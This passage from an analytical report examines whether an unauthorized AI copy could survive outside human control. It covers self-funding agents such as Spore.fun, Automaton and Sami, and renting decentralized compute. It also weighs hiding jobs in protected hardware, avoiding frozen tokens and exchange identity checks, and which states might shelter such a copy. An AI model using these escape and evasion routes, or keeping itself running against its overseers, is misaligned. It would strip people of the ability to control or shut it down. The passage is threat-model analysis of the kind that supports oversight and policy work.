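and an average payment of about $145 a month for each active lease. An agent that rents its model from an AI company would fit in easily among these customers. Akash even offers a service that starts ready-made agents such as OpenClaw with one click.

Akash is also trying to recruit people with gaming graphics cards at home. Its Homenode program, which opened for early access in February 2026, accepts cards such as the RTX 5090. Javed points out that a network of homes in many countries would survive an attack on any one data center. Such a network would also be harder to police than a few dozen commercial owners. However, a single gaming card can hold only a small model.

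### Splitting a model across distant machines

In principle, a copy could rent many gaming cards and divide a large model's layers among them, as Anthropic's researchers did with TV boxes. To produce a token, the model has to go through every layer in order, so

*time per token ≥ number of machines × delay between machines*

A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would need about 40 RTX 5090s to hold its weights and some working memory. If the GPUs were in different cities and each handover between them took 50 milliseconds, every token would take at least two seconds, and a 500-token answer about 17 minutes. Inside one data center, each handover takes well under a millisecond and adds little delay.

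Smaller models run faster. Petals, a research system that splits models across volunteers' computers, ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to about six tokens a second. A group of machines can also work on several answers at once, which raises total output without making any single answer faster.

Reliability falls as the number of machines grows. If each of 40 home computers has a 99% chance of staying on through a given day, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^40, or 67%. The copy would need spares and would have to reload parts of the model every few days. Any of the 40 owners could also interrupt it. Splitting therefore makes the most sense for models that are only slightly too big for one card.

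### Hiding a job from the machine's owner

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, so the machine's owner cannot read a customer's files, passwords or wallet keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make chips with this feature, which banks and hospitals use to hide sensitive data from their cloud providers.

The customer also needs proof that the protection is real. In a step called attestation, the chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature before sending any secrets. Without this step, a dishonest owner could pretend to have a protected chip.

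Akash introduced protected hardware in 2026, but according to an Akash post reproduced in Simplify's *Akash Network*, attestation was not yet part of the rental process at the time. The post also lists limits of the H100 generation. Data moves into the protected chip at only about 4 gigabytes a second, which would add half a minute to loading a 119-gigabyte model. Links between these chips are not encrypted, so a model spread across several of them would have weaker protection.

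Physical access can also defeat the protection. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected processors by intercepting their memory traffic. It requires physical access to the machine, which its owner has, and less than $1,000 of equipment.

Even perfect hardware protection would only hide what a job is doing. The owner can still see how much electricity and data the machine uses, and can switch it off after a complaint. Protected hardware therefore defends against theft and inspection, but does little to keep a copy running if its behavior draws complaints. It might help a copy that draws none, because an owner who doesn't know what a job is has less reason to remove it.

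### What self-funding requires

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as one that can pay for itself, move between machines and adapt without continuing human help. They give a condition for breaking even over a period such as a week:

*expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts*

An agent that meets this condition can still lose its only machine, however much money it has. Qu and colleagues add that for a family of agents to last, new ones must start faster than existing ones are removed. This is the condition *b > d* from the earlier model of copying and removal. In practice it depends on the first condition, because each new agent needs a machine.

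They find little evidence that agents can meet the first condition for long. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Agents have improved much since then, but a failed project still costs money. In the most encouraging case they cite, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The Chinese company MiniMax has reported a running cost of $1 an hour for one of its models. At that rate, the agent would have had about $32 left over. One week's blog income is weak evidence of the next week's, since the platform could stop paying or close the account.

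An agent can also spend money without doing any work. Bankless explains that always-on agents wake at regular intervals to look for tasks and must pay for model use each time.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to let agents reproduce on their own earnings. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out protected hardware for cryptocurrency, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issued a meme coin (a token whose price depends almost entirely on attention), promoted it on X, and used the proceeds to rent Phala's hardware. An agent could produce offspring once its coin reached a total valuation of $500,000, and was supposed to delete itself if it missed that target within a set time, such as 14 days.

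For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong studied the experiment for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers. The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still alive, with $114,072 in its wallet.

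That balance would pay to rent two H100s for more than two years at November 2026 prices, if the agent could spend it at its stated value. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can raise enough money to rent powerful hardware. But the money came from people speculating on a novelty, and the offspring did not last. If many agents tried the same idea, the later ones would probably attract far fewer buyers.

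People also did more to keep the agents going than the project's rules implied. Automated traders watched the parent agents' wallets and bought up each new coin as soon as it appeared, which left the new agent without funds. The developers wrote one defense, found that it hurt ordinary buyers, and replaced it with another. They also kept a switch that could shut down any agent. So these agents were not unauthorized copies, and their survival is weak evidence about how well agents would survive without human help.

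The agents also relied on X, which limits daily posts, requires a verified phone number for some automated accounts and can suspend those it considers manipulative. Hu and Rong conclude that running in protected hardware does not free an agent from dependence on such companies. An agent that sold services privately would depend less on one website, but customers would still need a way to find it.

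Adam and Eve had identical code but developed different preferences after two weeks of separate conversations. Adam posted that it wanted no human involvement in its offspring, while Eve welcomed suggestions. This fits the earlier point that memories can supply the variation that selection needs. However, Tong turned the difference into separate rules for the two lineages, so a person helped pass it on. The memories were also easy to corrupt. Users repeated an insult until an agent began applying it to itself or others. Investigators could presumably mislead a rogue agent in a similar way.

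The bot Terminal of Truths is a related case that needs the same caution. It received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024, and a coin associated with it later reached a value of about $1 billion. Hu and Rong say the bot issued the coin itself, but by most accounts an anonymous user created the coin and the bot then promoted it. The bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after it throughout.

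### Automaton and the agent called Sami

In February 2026, the entrepreneur Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an open-source agent with a wallet that can rent servers, buy domain names, rewrite its own code and start copies of itself. Wen's description of the project includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

Wen said within days that thousands of these agents were running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). But Wen was buying server credits for them, $1,000 at a time, and had reached the limit on several personal credit cards. The agents used up each batch of credits within minutes, so as a group they were not covering their costs.

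Wen was vague about what the agents earned and compared them to traders who keep a profitable strategy secret. That is a fair reason not to describe a strategy, but it doesn't explain why Wen gave no total for earnings. Without that total or a record of how many agents ran out of money, the number of agents started shows only that many people wanted to try the software.

The agents depended on Wen's company for infrastructure as well as money. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* compares the agent's published code to a body and the company's unpublished platform to the system that keeps the body alive. Sigil Wen mentions buying more servers for that platform, Conway Cloud. The company could switch off every agent that stayed there. Somebody could adapt the published code to rent machines elsewhere, but they would have to replace much of what the platform does.

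COAI Research's *Position* treats Automaton as an early sign of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over economic activity. That would require many profitable agents, and Wen has not shown that even one covered its own costs for long.

One AI agent may have funded itself. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* recounts a thread on X about a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money. The sixth, called Sami, looked for paid programming tasks, bid for jobs on marketplaces for agents and sold books it had written. It was still running after five months.

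The story relies on that thread and includes no earnings figures. If Sami cost less than $4 a day to run, its original $600 would have lasted five months without any income. Sami might well have earned something, but a record of its wallet would be much better evidence of that than its age.

### Whether the law can reach an agent

Haseeb Qureshi, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, argues in Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026) that cryptocurrency suits AI agents better than people. An agent can read the code of a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement) and work out exactly what the contract will do, whereas the outcome of a lawsuit depends on the court, the judge and the jury. He also says that "you cannot enforce the law against an AI agent", because nobody can jail one, and concludes that agents have an advantage in crime.

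Taken further, this would mean that crypto-paid markets already supply everything a rogue AI needs, and that it could earn money, hold it and buy computing power without ever dealing with anyone who answers to a court.

The argument is stronger for the wallet than for the computer. No bank has to approve a wallet, and whoever has the keys can use it. A smart contract can release a payment for computing every six seconds, but it can't check whether the machine's owner has copied the customer's files or is running the job on the promised chip. Io.net's falsified machines show how readily people cheat when a network pays for hardware it can't verify.

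The larger problem is that a blockchain does not run the AI model. Thousands of computers execute the same small program on a blockchain, so the program survives if any one of them disappears. A large language model is far too big to run that way, so it has to run on particular chips that somebody owns.

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop the main programs. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars.

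Tornado Cash's programs kept running after the sanctions, but its website went offline, the code-sharing site GitHub removed its code, and the companies that connect most users to Ethereum blocked access to it. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, froze about $75,000 in USDC at the sanctioned addresses. The tracing company Chainalysis found that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions. Technically skilled users could still reach it, and deposits had grown again by 2024.

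A federal appeals court then ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allows the Treasury to block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The court held that a program is not property if nobody can change it or keep others from using it, because nobody can own such a program. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

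The ruling did not protect the developers. A Dutch court had already sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges. The programs kept running throughout both trials. Prosecuting someone who released a rogue AI might likewise deter others without stopping the AI.

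Sanctions on a rogue agent could run into the same legal difficulty as those on Tornado Cash if nobody owned the agent. But Tornado Cash survived because it needed no particular machine, while an AI copy depends on specific chips, which would clearly be property.

### Where pressure still works

**Token issuers** can freeze a wallet that holds their tokens, as Circle did. This would hurt an agent that kept its savings in USDC. Customers on Akash paid in a version of USDC until March 2026, but they now pay in ACT, which they can get by burning AKT. AKT has no issuer with a similar power over individual wallets. An agent that avoided dollar-backed tokens would avoid the risk of an issuer freezing its funds, but it would have to hold tokens whose prices swing widely. AKT fell from about $0.37 to $0.28 in the five weeks to 5 February 2026, so an agent that held its funds in AKT would have lost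 almost a quarter of their value.

**Exchanges** let an agent convert one form of money into another. Large ones check identities and can refuse deposits from a listed wallet. Exchanges that run as programs on a blockchain generally do neither, so a skilled agent could often avoid the large ones, especially if it earned and spent only cryptocurrency. Companies that trace payments could still see its trades.

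**Websites** have more leverage because an agent needs customers. X could have cut off Spore.fun's income by suspending a handful of accounts. Freelance marketplaces, online shops and AI companies can also close accounts. An agent that rents its model is especially exposed to this, although some services that resell access to many models accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues also describe agents whose copies all share a wallet or send part of their income to the developer, which would make it easier to trace a whole family of agents from one known member.

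Machine owners have the most direct control over an agent because they can end its lease. Investigators would have to persuade each new owner in turn, and an agent with good automatic recovery might find another machine before they had finished dealing with the previous owner. But a government could warn all the owners in advance and give them a list of wallets to refuse. On Akash in May 2026, that would have meant contacting 61 providers.

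## Case histories of states that tolerate cybercriminals

A government that wants a customer removed from a server abroad usually needs help from the local authorities, who may be unable to give it or may have reasons to refuse. Two classifications help sort these reasons.

In *Cyber Mercenaries*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three relationships between states and hackers by how closely the state controls the hackers. In delegation, the state hires hackers and supervises them tightly, as the US military does with private contractors. In orchestration, which Maurer illustrates with Iran and Syria, the state supports hackers who share its aims but doesn't direct each operation. In "sanctioning", in the sense of approving, the state knows what hackers are doing and lets them continue. Maurer finds this mainly in the former Soviet Union.

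Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, is less interested in who carried out an attack than in which government to blame for it. Tracing the attacking machines rarely succeeds, so Healey would hold governments responsible for major attacks that come from their territory. A ten-level scale describes how deeply a government is involved:

| Level | Healey's term | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
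| 1 | State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| 2 | State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop the attack |
| 3 | State-ignored | Knows about the attack and takes no action |
| 4 | State-encouraged | Encourages the attackers as a matter of policy |
| 5 | State-shaped | Gives the attackers some support |
| 6 | State-coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details |
| 7 | State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf |
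| 8 | State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own forces, which attack without permission |
| 9 | State-executed | Attacks with its own forces |
| 10 | State-integrated | Combines its own forces with outsiders |

Levels 2 and 3 can look the same from abroad because nobody gets arrested in either case, but they need different remedies. Training and equipment can help police who lack them, but won't make a government pursue criminals it prefers to leave alone. The best way to tell the two levels apart is to look at what officials do after someone gives them a suspect's name and address.

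Russia fails to pursue cybercriminals mostly because it is unwilling to, rather than unable. According to a review of Maurer's book in Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Russia and China include control over information in their idea of security, because content can threaten stability at home. Russian police regularly track down people who criticize the war in Ukraine online, so they can identify internet users when they want to.

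### Russia's bargain with its hackers

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. China, Brazil and many European countries also refuse or restrict the extradition of their own citizens. Russian courts can try citizens for crimes committed abroad, and the extradition ban protects hackers only because Russian prosecutors rarely bring such cases.

The protection also ends when a suspect leaves the country. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) lists three cases in about three months, involving malware, bank fraud and the hacking of government and private organizations. In *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, Eckel describes the arrest of Denis Obrezko, a former employee of Russia's security service, the FSB, and says such arrests abroad have become relatively rare. Someone convicted abroad may still return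 home early. Roman Seleznev, who was serving a 27-year American sentence for hacking, returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

Russian hackers operate under an unspoken "social contract" with the Kremlin, according to Sherman's *Take the bribe but watch your back* (2024). They are expected to attack mainly foreign targets, avoid undermining Russia's geopolitical aims and respond when the government asks for something. Much Russian malware therefore checks a computer's language settings and leaves Russian-language machines alone. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) found that since May 2024 ransomware operators have also forbidden attacks on the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, India and Brazil.

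Hackers give officials money or services in return for protection. In 2016, Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB officer in the city of Perm, discovered six sellers of stolen American card data, offered them protection and took $1.7 million from them. He specialized in fighting cybercrime at the FSB, according to The Record's *Ex-FSB officer sentenced to 9 years in prison for helping Russian hackers*. In February 2022 a different agency, the Interior Ministry, arrested the six, and they informed on him. His lawyers argued that he was guilty only of fraud, because he had never delivered the protection he sold.

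The bribe comes to roughly $280,000 a year, about as much as MaxiDed's entire recorded surplus from 2011 to 2018. A host of that size could not have afforded to pay this much, though an officer would presumably charge a poorer client less.

Hackers who buy protection also cannot be sure what they are getting. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, describes an investigator who took 25 million rubles in cash from a hacker after promising to hide the hacker's money from the police and criminal gangs. The Record's *Moscow man accused of posing as FSB officer* reports that a man who was not an officer allegedly demanded a large payment from the ransomware group Conti to spare it from prosecution. The attempt would make little sense unless real officers made similar offers.

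### Evil Corp

Russia tolerated Evil Corp partly in return for services. The National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024) describes a group that was built around one Moscow family and extorted $300 million from victims worldwide. Its founder, Maksim Yakubets, brought in his father, his brother and two cousins.

Russian police found Yakubets early on and could have stopped him. In 2010 the FBI worked with Russian and Ukrainian investigators on a case whose targets included Yakubets, who laundered money from hacked bank accounts, and Evgeniy Bogachev, later the fugitive in the GameOver Zeus case. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine’s failed cybercrime investigation* (2021) describes how that partnership broke down. On 24 November 2010, Russian officers searched Yakubets's apartment while he was at home. Meduza's *The FSB's personal hackers* (2019) says he was easy to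 find because he used the same email address for hacking and for ordering a stroller. The Russians passed their findings to the United States and then took the case no further.

The National Crime Agency says Russian intelligence services assigned Evil Corp cyberattacks and espionage operations against NATO countries before 2019. Yakubets handled most of the contact with officials, and his father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former high-ranking officer in an FSB special unit, made introductions. When the United States sanctioned and indicted members of the group in December 2019, Benderskiy arranged security for its leaders and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

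The group therefore fell at two levels of Healey's scale at once, because the state ordered its espionage (level 7) and ignored its bank thefts (level 3). A single label for a country, or even for a gang, can hide such differences.

The National Crime Agency's evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. Yakubets's marriage and the fact that he has long remained free are fairly easy to check. For the espionage claim, the agency cites police intelligence and private companies without publishing the underlying material, and the agency is part of a government hostile to Russia. However, the claim is consistent with the US Treasury's 2019 statement that Yakubets had worked for the FSB and applied for permission to handle secret documents.

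Foreign pressure hurt Evil Corp without making Russia arrest anyone. Sanctions made it illegal for American victims to pay the group, so it kept changing the names of its ransomware. It also stopped using Dridex, its main malware, and members restricted their movements. It still obtained a $40 million ransom in 2020 or 2021, the largest on record at the time. National Crime Agency officials say the harm attributed to the group has fallen significantly since 2019. Sanctions probably explain only part of the decline, because Yakubets had begun to fall out with another senior member, Igor Turashev, several months before the sanctions began.

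### The REvil arrests

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that, at the request of the United States, it had raided the homes of 14 suspected members of the ransomware group REvil and seized 426 million rubles, $600,000 and 20 expensive cars. President Biden had pressed Vladimir Putin to act after REvil attacked customers of the software company Kaseya in July 2021.

Six weeks after the raids, Russia invaded Ukraine and its cooperation with the United States collapsed. Eight defendants stood trial, mainly for trafficking in stolen card data, and none was convicted of the attacks that had made the group famous. In October 2024 a military court in St. Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in prison. In June 2025 another court sentenced the other four to five years each and released them immediately.

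Four REvil members were sentenced to time served. Recorded Future reports this in one passage, but in another it says that REvil members received suspended sentences. Russian law generally counts a day in pretrial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony, so the four defendants' 41 months in detention counted as more than 61 months, enough to cover a five-year sentence.

More than three years in detention is a real punishment, although a light one by American standards. A US court sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who carried out attacks with REvil's ransomware, to 13 years and seven months. The arrests show that Russia could act against a major ransomware group at short notice when it expected something in return, although Sherman is right that Western media exaggerated how far they marked a change of policy.

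### The "Dark Covenant" reports

Recorded Future has described the relationship between the Russian state and cybercriminals in three reports. *Dark Covenant* (2021) divided it into direct associations with officials, indirect affiliations and tacit agreement, in which the lack of serious punishment suggests approval. *Dark Covenant 2.0* (2023) described how the invasion of Ukraine split cybercriminals, with some groups pledging loyalty to the Kremlin and others breaking up or taking new names. The third report, from October 2025, argues that Russia has moved from passively tolerating cybercriminals to actively managing them, protecting those it finds useful and sacrificing others.

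Leaked chats suggest that members of the ransomware group Conti dealt with several Russian intelligence services. One member prepared a list for military intelligence to review, and mentioned paying contacts in the foreign intelligence service who wanted information about COVID-19. German police named Vitalii Kovalev as the group's leader in 2025, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him.

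Cryptex was a cryptocurrency exchange that laundered money for criminals. The United States sanctioned it in September 2024, and about a week later Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million. Recorded Future doubts that anyone could prepare such a large operation in a week. It suspects that Russian authorities were already watching Cryptex and acted when foreign pressure made the exchange a liability. Money launderers also have less to offer Russian intelligence services than hackers with access to foreign networks.

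This is a reasonable reading of the two cases, but the theory is hard to test. If arrests count as theater and their absence as protection, almost anything the Russian police do will fit. Recorded Future presents the arrests since May 2024 as a response to Operation Endgame, but its timeline directly links only two of eight events to that operation. One of the two was the arrest of a member of Trickbot, a supposedly well-protected group with close ties to Conti.

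Sherman argues that control is less centralized, with officers and hackers making their own deals and agencies competing with one another. The Perm case supports this view, since the Interior Ministry exposed an FSB officer. Recorded Future accepts that such bribery and rivalries exist. If the Kremlin manages the market, a diplomatic deal could within days close a Russian host that shelters something dangerous. If individual officers sell protection, the host could stay open despite such a deal, or close because its patron lost a quarrel unrelated to its customers.

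### When Russia withdrew its tolerance

The known cases have some patterns in common.

| Start of action | Target | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Lurk, a hacking group | It stole from Russian banks |
| January 2022 | REvil | American pressure before the invasion of Ukraine |
| February 2022 | Six card-data sellers in Perm | Unclear |
| October 2024 | Cryptex and a related payment system | Western pressure and little value to intelligence services |
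| March 2025 | Operators of the Mamont malware | It stole from Russian bank customers |
| April 2025 | The host Aeza | It served a drug market that sold to Russians |
| August 2026 | Cryptocurrency exchanges in Moscow's financial district | The FSB accused them of laundering stolen cash |

The Moscow Times' *FSB Raids Moscow City Crypto Exchanges Accused of Laundering Stolen Cash* (2026) reports more than 20 arrests in the last of these cases. Like the Cryptex raids, this operation targeted the people who handle the money.

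Lurk, a group of hackers who stole from Russian banks, is the clearest example of the rule against domestic victims. Police arrested the hackers in 2016, and Sherman says Russia imprisoned 21 of them in 2022 after one published material suggesting that the FSB had recruited the group to hack the Democratic Party. The thefts explain the imprisonment better than the publication does, because the arrests came before it. Officials never publicly investigated the claims about the FSB.

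The Perm case does not fit the pattern well, because the six sold data stolen from Americans. Sherman suggests that the US government may have negotiated the arrests, that Russian customers may have used the shops to hide purchases from financial regulators, or that the Kremlin may have wanted to look tough on hackers. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

Most of the other cases involved harm to Russians or foreign pressure. The amount of damage abroad seems to have mattered much less. The safety of a Russian host's customers can also depend on what its other customers do. An AI copy that rented from Aeza and attacked nobody in Russia could still have lost its server because another customer ran a drug market.

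Such histories are good evidence of what officials wanted, what they took in exchange and what made them change course, but not of how often officials tolerate hackers. Measuring that would require counting all the hackers the Russian authorities knew about, including those they quietly left alone. Outsiders see only a small, unrepresentative set of cases, drawn from leaked chats, foreign indictments and quarrels between agencies. Recorded Future found signs of arrests that neither side had made public, so the authorities may also act more often than the table suggests. Sherman cites an estimate that 74% of the world's ransomware revenue in 2021 went to hackers linked to Russia, but it does not measure how many of those hackers officials knowingly spared.

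The British think tank Chatham House (2026) adds that many of these groups change roles or identities over time. An accurate description of a gang's relationship with the state may therefore be out of date within a year or two.

### North Korea

The North Korean state commits cybercrime itself. Hackers in government units such as Bureau 121, part of the military intelligence service, steal money for the state. In February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The security blog Hive Security attributes the theft to the Lazarus Group, an outside name for some of these hackers, and the FBI also blamed North Korea. Theft by a state's own hackers is level 9 on Healey's scale.

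Foreign governments can't ask North Korea to prosecute the Lazarus Group, so they have tried sanctions. In 2022 the United States proposed a UN Security Council resolution that detailed the group's activities and would have tightened sanctions on North Korea. China and Russia vetoed it, according to Chatham House (2026).

Although North Korea breaks international rules on hacking, it would be a poor haven for anyone the state doesn't control. It has only about 1,000 IPv4 addresses and connects to the rest of the world through China and Russia. The government allows few residents to use the global internet, and there is no market where a foreigner could rent a server.

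North Korea's hackers also need permissive jurisdictions abroad, because they have to convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. The US Treasury found that Huione Group, a financial company in Cambodia, laundered at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. About $37 million of that came from North Korean thefts, and much of the rest came from online fraud.

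### The scam compounds of Cambodia and Myanmar

Much of that fraud takes place in scam compounds, guarded sites where workers persuade strangers online to send money, often through fake romances or investments. Many of the workers are trafficking victims who cannot leave. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held in such conditions.

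Local elites profit from the scam compounds as landlords and protectors. In May 2025 the United States sanctioned the Karen National Army, a militia on Myanmar's border with Thailand, accusing it of leasing land to scam operators and selling them electricity and security. Myanmar's military government was partly unable and partly unwilling to close those compounds, because it was fighting a civil war and relied on such militias to hold the border. Cambodia's government, by contrast, controls its whole territory, and some of the accused there are close to its leaders.

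The largest action came on 14 October 2025, when the United States and the United Kingdom sanctioned Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Prosecutors in New York charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with running compounds that used forced labor, and asked a court to confiscate bitcoin worth about $15 billion. Chen had advised two Cambodian prime ministers. The company denied the accusations. The US government also cut Huione off from the American financial system that month.

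Cambodia revoked Chen's Cambodian citizenship in December 2025, then arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China, where he was born, rather than to the United States. A rule against extraditing citizens therefore offers little protection if the government is willing to revoke citizenship.

China had been increasing its pressure for longer. In late 2023 rebel groups in northern Myanmar announced that they would wipe out the scams, then captured the Kokang region, whose ruling families ran many compounds. Many observers think China approved of the offensive. Chinese courts later tried members of the families, and in January 2026 China executed 11 people linked to the Ming family.

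In January 2025 traffickers took a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, from Thailand to a compound in Myanmar. The outcry in China threatened Thailand's tourist trade, and in February Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to five areas across the border. About 7,000 people came out of the compounds in the following weeks. The compounds that stayed open used generators and Starlink satellite terminals. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected compounds that October, around the time Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds.

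In February 2026 Cambodian officials said they had closed nearly 200 sites, but managers can rent new buildings. Many workers and bosses had left before the police arrived, so some of the business probably moved elsewhere. The effects of Western sanctions are hard to separate from those of Chinese pressure, because both peaked within a few months of each other. China had the more direct influence, since it is a major source of trade and investment for both countries and can try the suspects itself.

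A US congressional commission argued in July 2025 that Beijing mainly pursued operations that defrauded Chinese people, which gave the gangs a reason to target Americans instead. If so, the result resembles the Russian custom of avoiding domestic victims, except that these gangs avoid the citizens of their host country's strongest neighbor.

### Whether tolerance breaks international law

Tolerance by itself does not make a state legally responsible for what hackers do. According to Chatham House, a private group's attack counts as the state's own act mainly in three situations:

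- National law has given the group some governmental authority.
- The group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- The state later adopts the attack as its own.

The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. Paying hackers or suggesting targets is not enough to establish it, so state responsibility based on control starts at about level 7 on Healey's scale. Chatham House thinks a ransomware group like LockBit would probably not meet the standard. North Korea's Bureau 121 does not need to meet it because the bureau is part of the state.

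A second approach is to hold the state responsible for its own failure to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. In 2015 a UN group of government experts adopted a similar but voluntary norm for cyberspace.

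States disagree about whether this duty, known as due diligence, is legally binding online. Most of those that have published a position say it is, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept it as customary law (rules that bind states without a treaty). The American and British governments are among those that complain most about Russian hackers, but they reject the rule that Russia could most clearly be accused of breaking. One possible reason is that attackers also rent many servers in America and Britain, so a binding duty would apply there too. Chatham House also notes that some states prefer unclear rules because they run their own cyber operations.

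The disagreement over whether states have a duty of due diligence affects how a victim state can respond. A state harmed by a breach of international law may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disabling servers in the other country. They must be proportionate and must not involve force. France and Switzerland have said that a breach of due diligence could justify them, but a government that denies the duty exists cannot easily make this argument.

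Even governments that accept a duty to act against cyberattacks from their territory disagree on what it requires. They dispute whether it applies only when a state knows about the attacks or also when it should have known, and whether the state must prevent attacks or only stop those under way. Because the duty is to make an effort, a poor country that tries and fails has not broken it. No state has yet publicly tied a cyberattack to a specific violation of international law by another state. Chatham House suggests borrowing an approach from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. A listing makes banks wary of a country, which may persuade its government more effectively than a legal argument.

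### The two cybercrime conventions

The Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001, is the main treaty now in force on cooperation against cybercrime. Its roughly 80 member states must outlaw hacking and online fraud, preserve electronic evidence for one another and keep a contact point open around the clock. Russia, China, North Korea, Cambodia and Myanmar have not joined. Russia objects in particular to a provision that lets police obtain data stored in another member country without that country's permission if the person entitled to disclose the data agrees.

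Russia proposed a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted as the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and drew 72 signatories there, including Russia, China and the European Union, but not the United States. Signing alone does not commit a state to the treaty's obligations. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and it did not appear to have reached that number by early December 2026. The UN's convention on organized crime, which also needed 40 ratifications, took almost three years to enter into force.

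Both treaties leave a reluctant government several ways to say no.

| Request | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|
| Evidence or other legal help | Harm to the state's sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests |
| Help with conduct that is legal in the state receiving the request | In many cases, the lack of a matching crime in its own law |
| Extradition of a citizen | Domestic law that forbids it, though the state must then submit the case to its own prosecutors if asked |
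| Extradition for a political purpose | Under the UN convention, substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, nationality or similar characteristics |

Some of these exceptions protect people from abuse. Human rights groups worry that repressive governments will use the UN convention to pursue critics abroad, since it covers the exchange of electronic evidence on any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Making it harder for states to refuse requests would put more dissidents at risk.

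The duty to submit a case to local prosecutors would probably not have led to a trial for Yakubets. Russia could have accepted an American request, passed it to a prosecutor and announced some months later that the evidence was insufficient. It could also have refused to share its own evidence by citing essential interests, which it alone would have defined. The UN convention lets states take disputes to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of this when it joins.

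The conventions are more useful at level 2 of Healey's scale, where officials want to help but lack a law against the conduct, trained investigators or a quick way to send evidence abroad. A host in such a country could stop being safe within a few years after the country ratifies a convention.

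## Whether a government would shelter a rogue AI: analogy and crisis exercises

No government is known to have sheltered an unauthorized AI copy, so predictions rest on how governments treat cybercriminals and on exercises in which officials and analysts role-play responses to an invented crisis.

Russian officials have tended to protect hackers who pay them, work for them and leave Russians alone. A rogue AI could offer some of the same things. But a government can copy an AI, which it can't do with a hacker, and this changes much of what it would consider in deciding whether to shelter one.

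### What a host would gain

Money would tempt an official more than a government. The security officer in Perm took bribes worth about $280,000 a year. A copy of a trillion-parameter model pays about $408,000 a year in rent at November prices, so paying the same bribes would raise its costs by more than two thirds. A copy on two H100s pays only $51,000 in rent and would need more than six times its usual income to pay them. Sums of this size are trivial to a state like North Korea, whose hackers took $1.5 billion in one theft.

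Useful skills are a stronger motive for shelter, but a government could use them without leaving the rogue copy running. Russian intelligence services needed Evil Corp's members free because nobody else could supply their skills and contacts. An AI's skills are in its weights, and its contacts and passwords are in files. A government that found a copy on a local server could seize the machine, duplicate everything on it and run the model under its own control. If the model is open-weight, the government can download it. It would have a reason to leave the copy running only if shutting it down would lose something, such as live access to a foreign network or secrets locked inside protected hardware.

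American participants in the RAND exercise described below also wanted to capture and analyze versions of the rogue AI, so the temptation to study such a model isn't limited to hostile states.

A rogue AI sheltered to do deniable harm to a government's rivals could also harm the government's own country. Russian gangs program their malware to skip Russian-language machines, but an AI that chose its own targets might not follow such a rule. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive malware aimed at Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. A government could reduce this risk by choosing the AI copy's targets, but its instructions would then be evidence that it controlled the copy.

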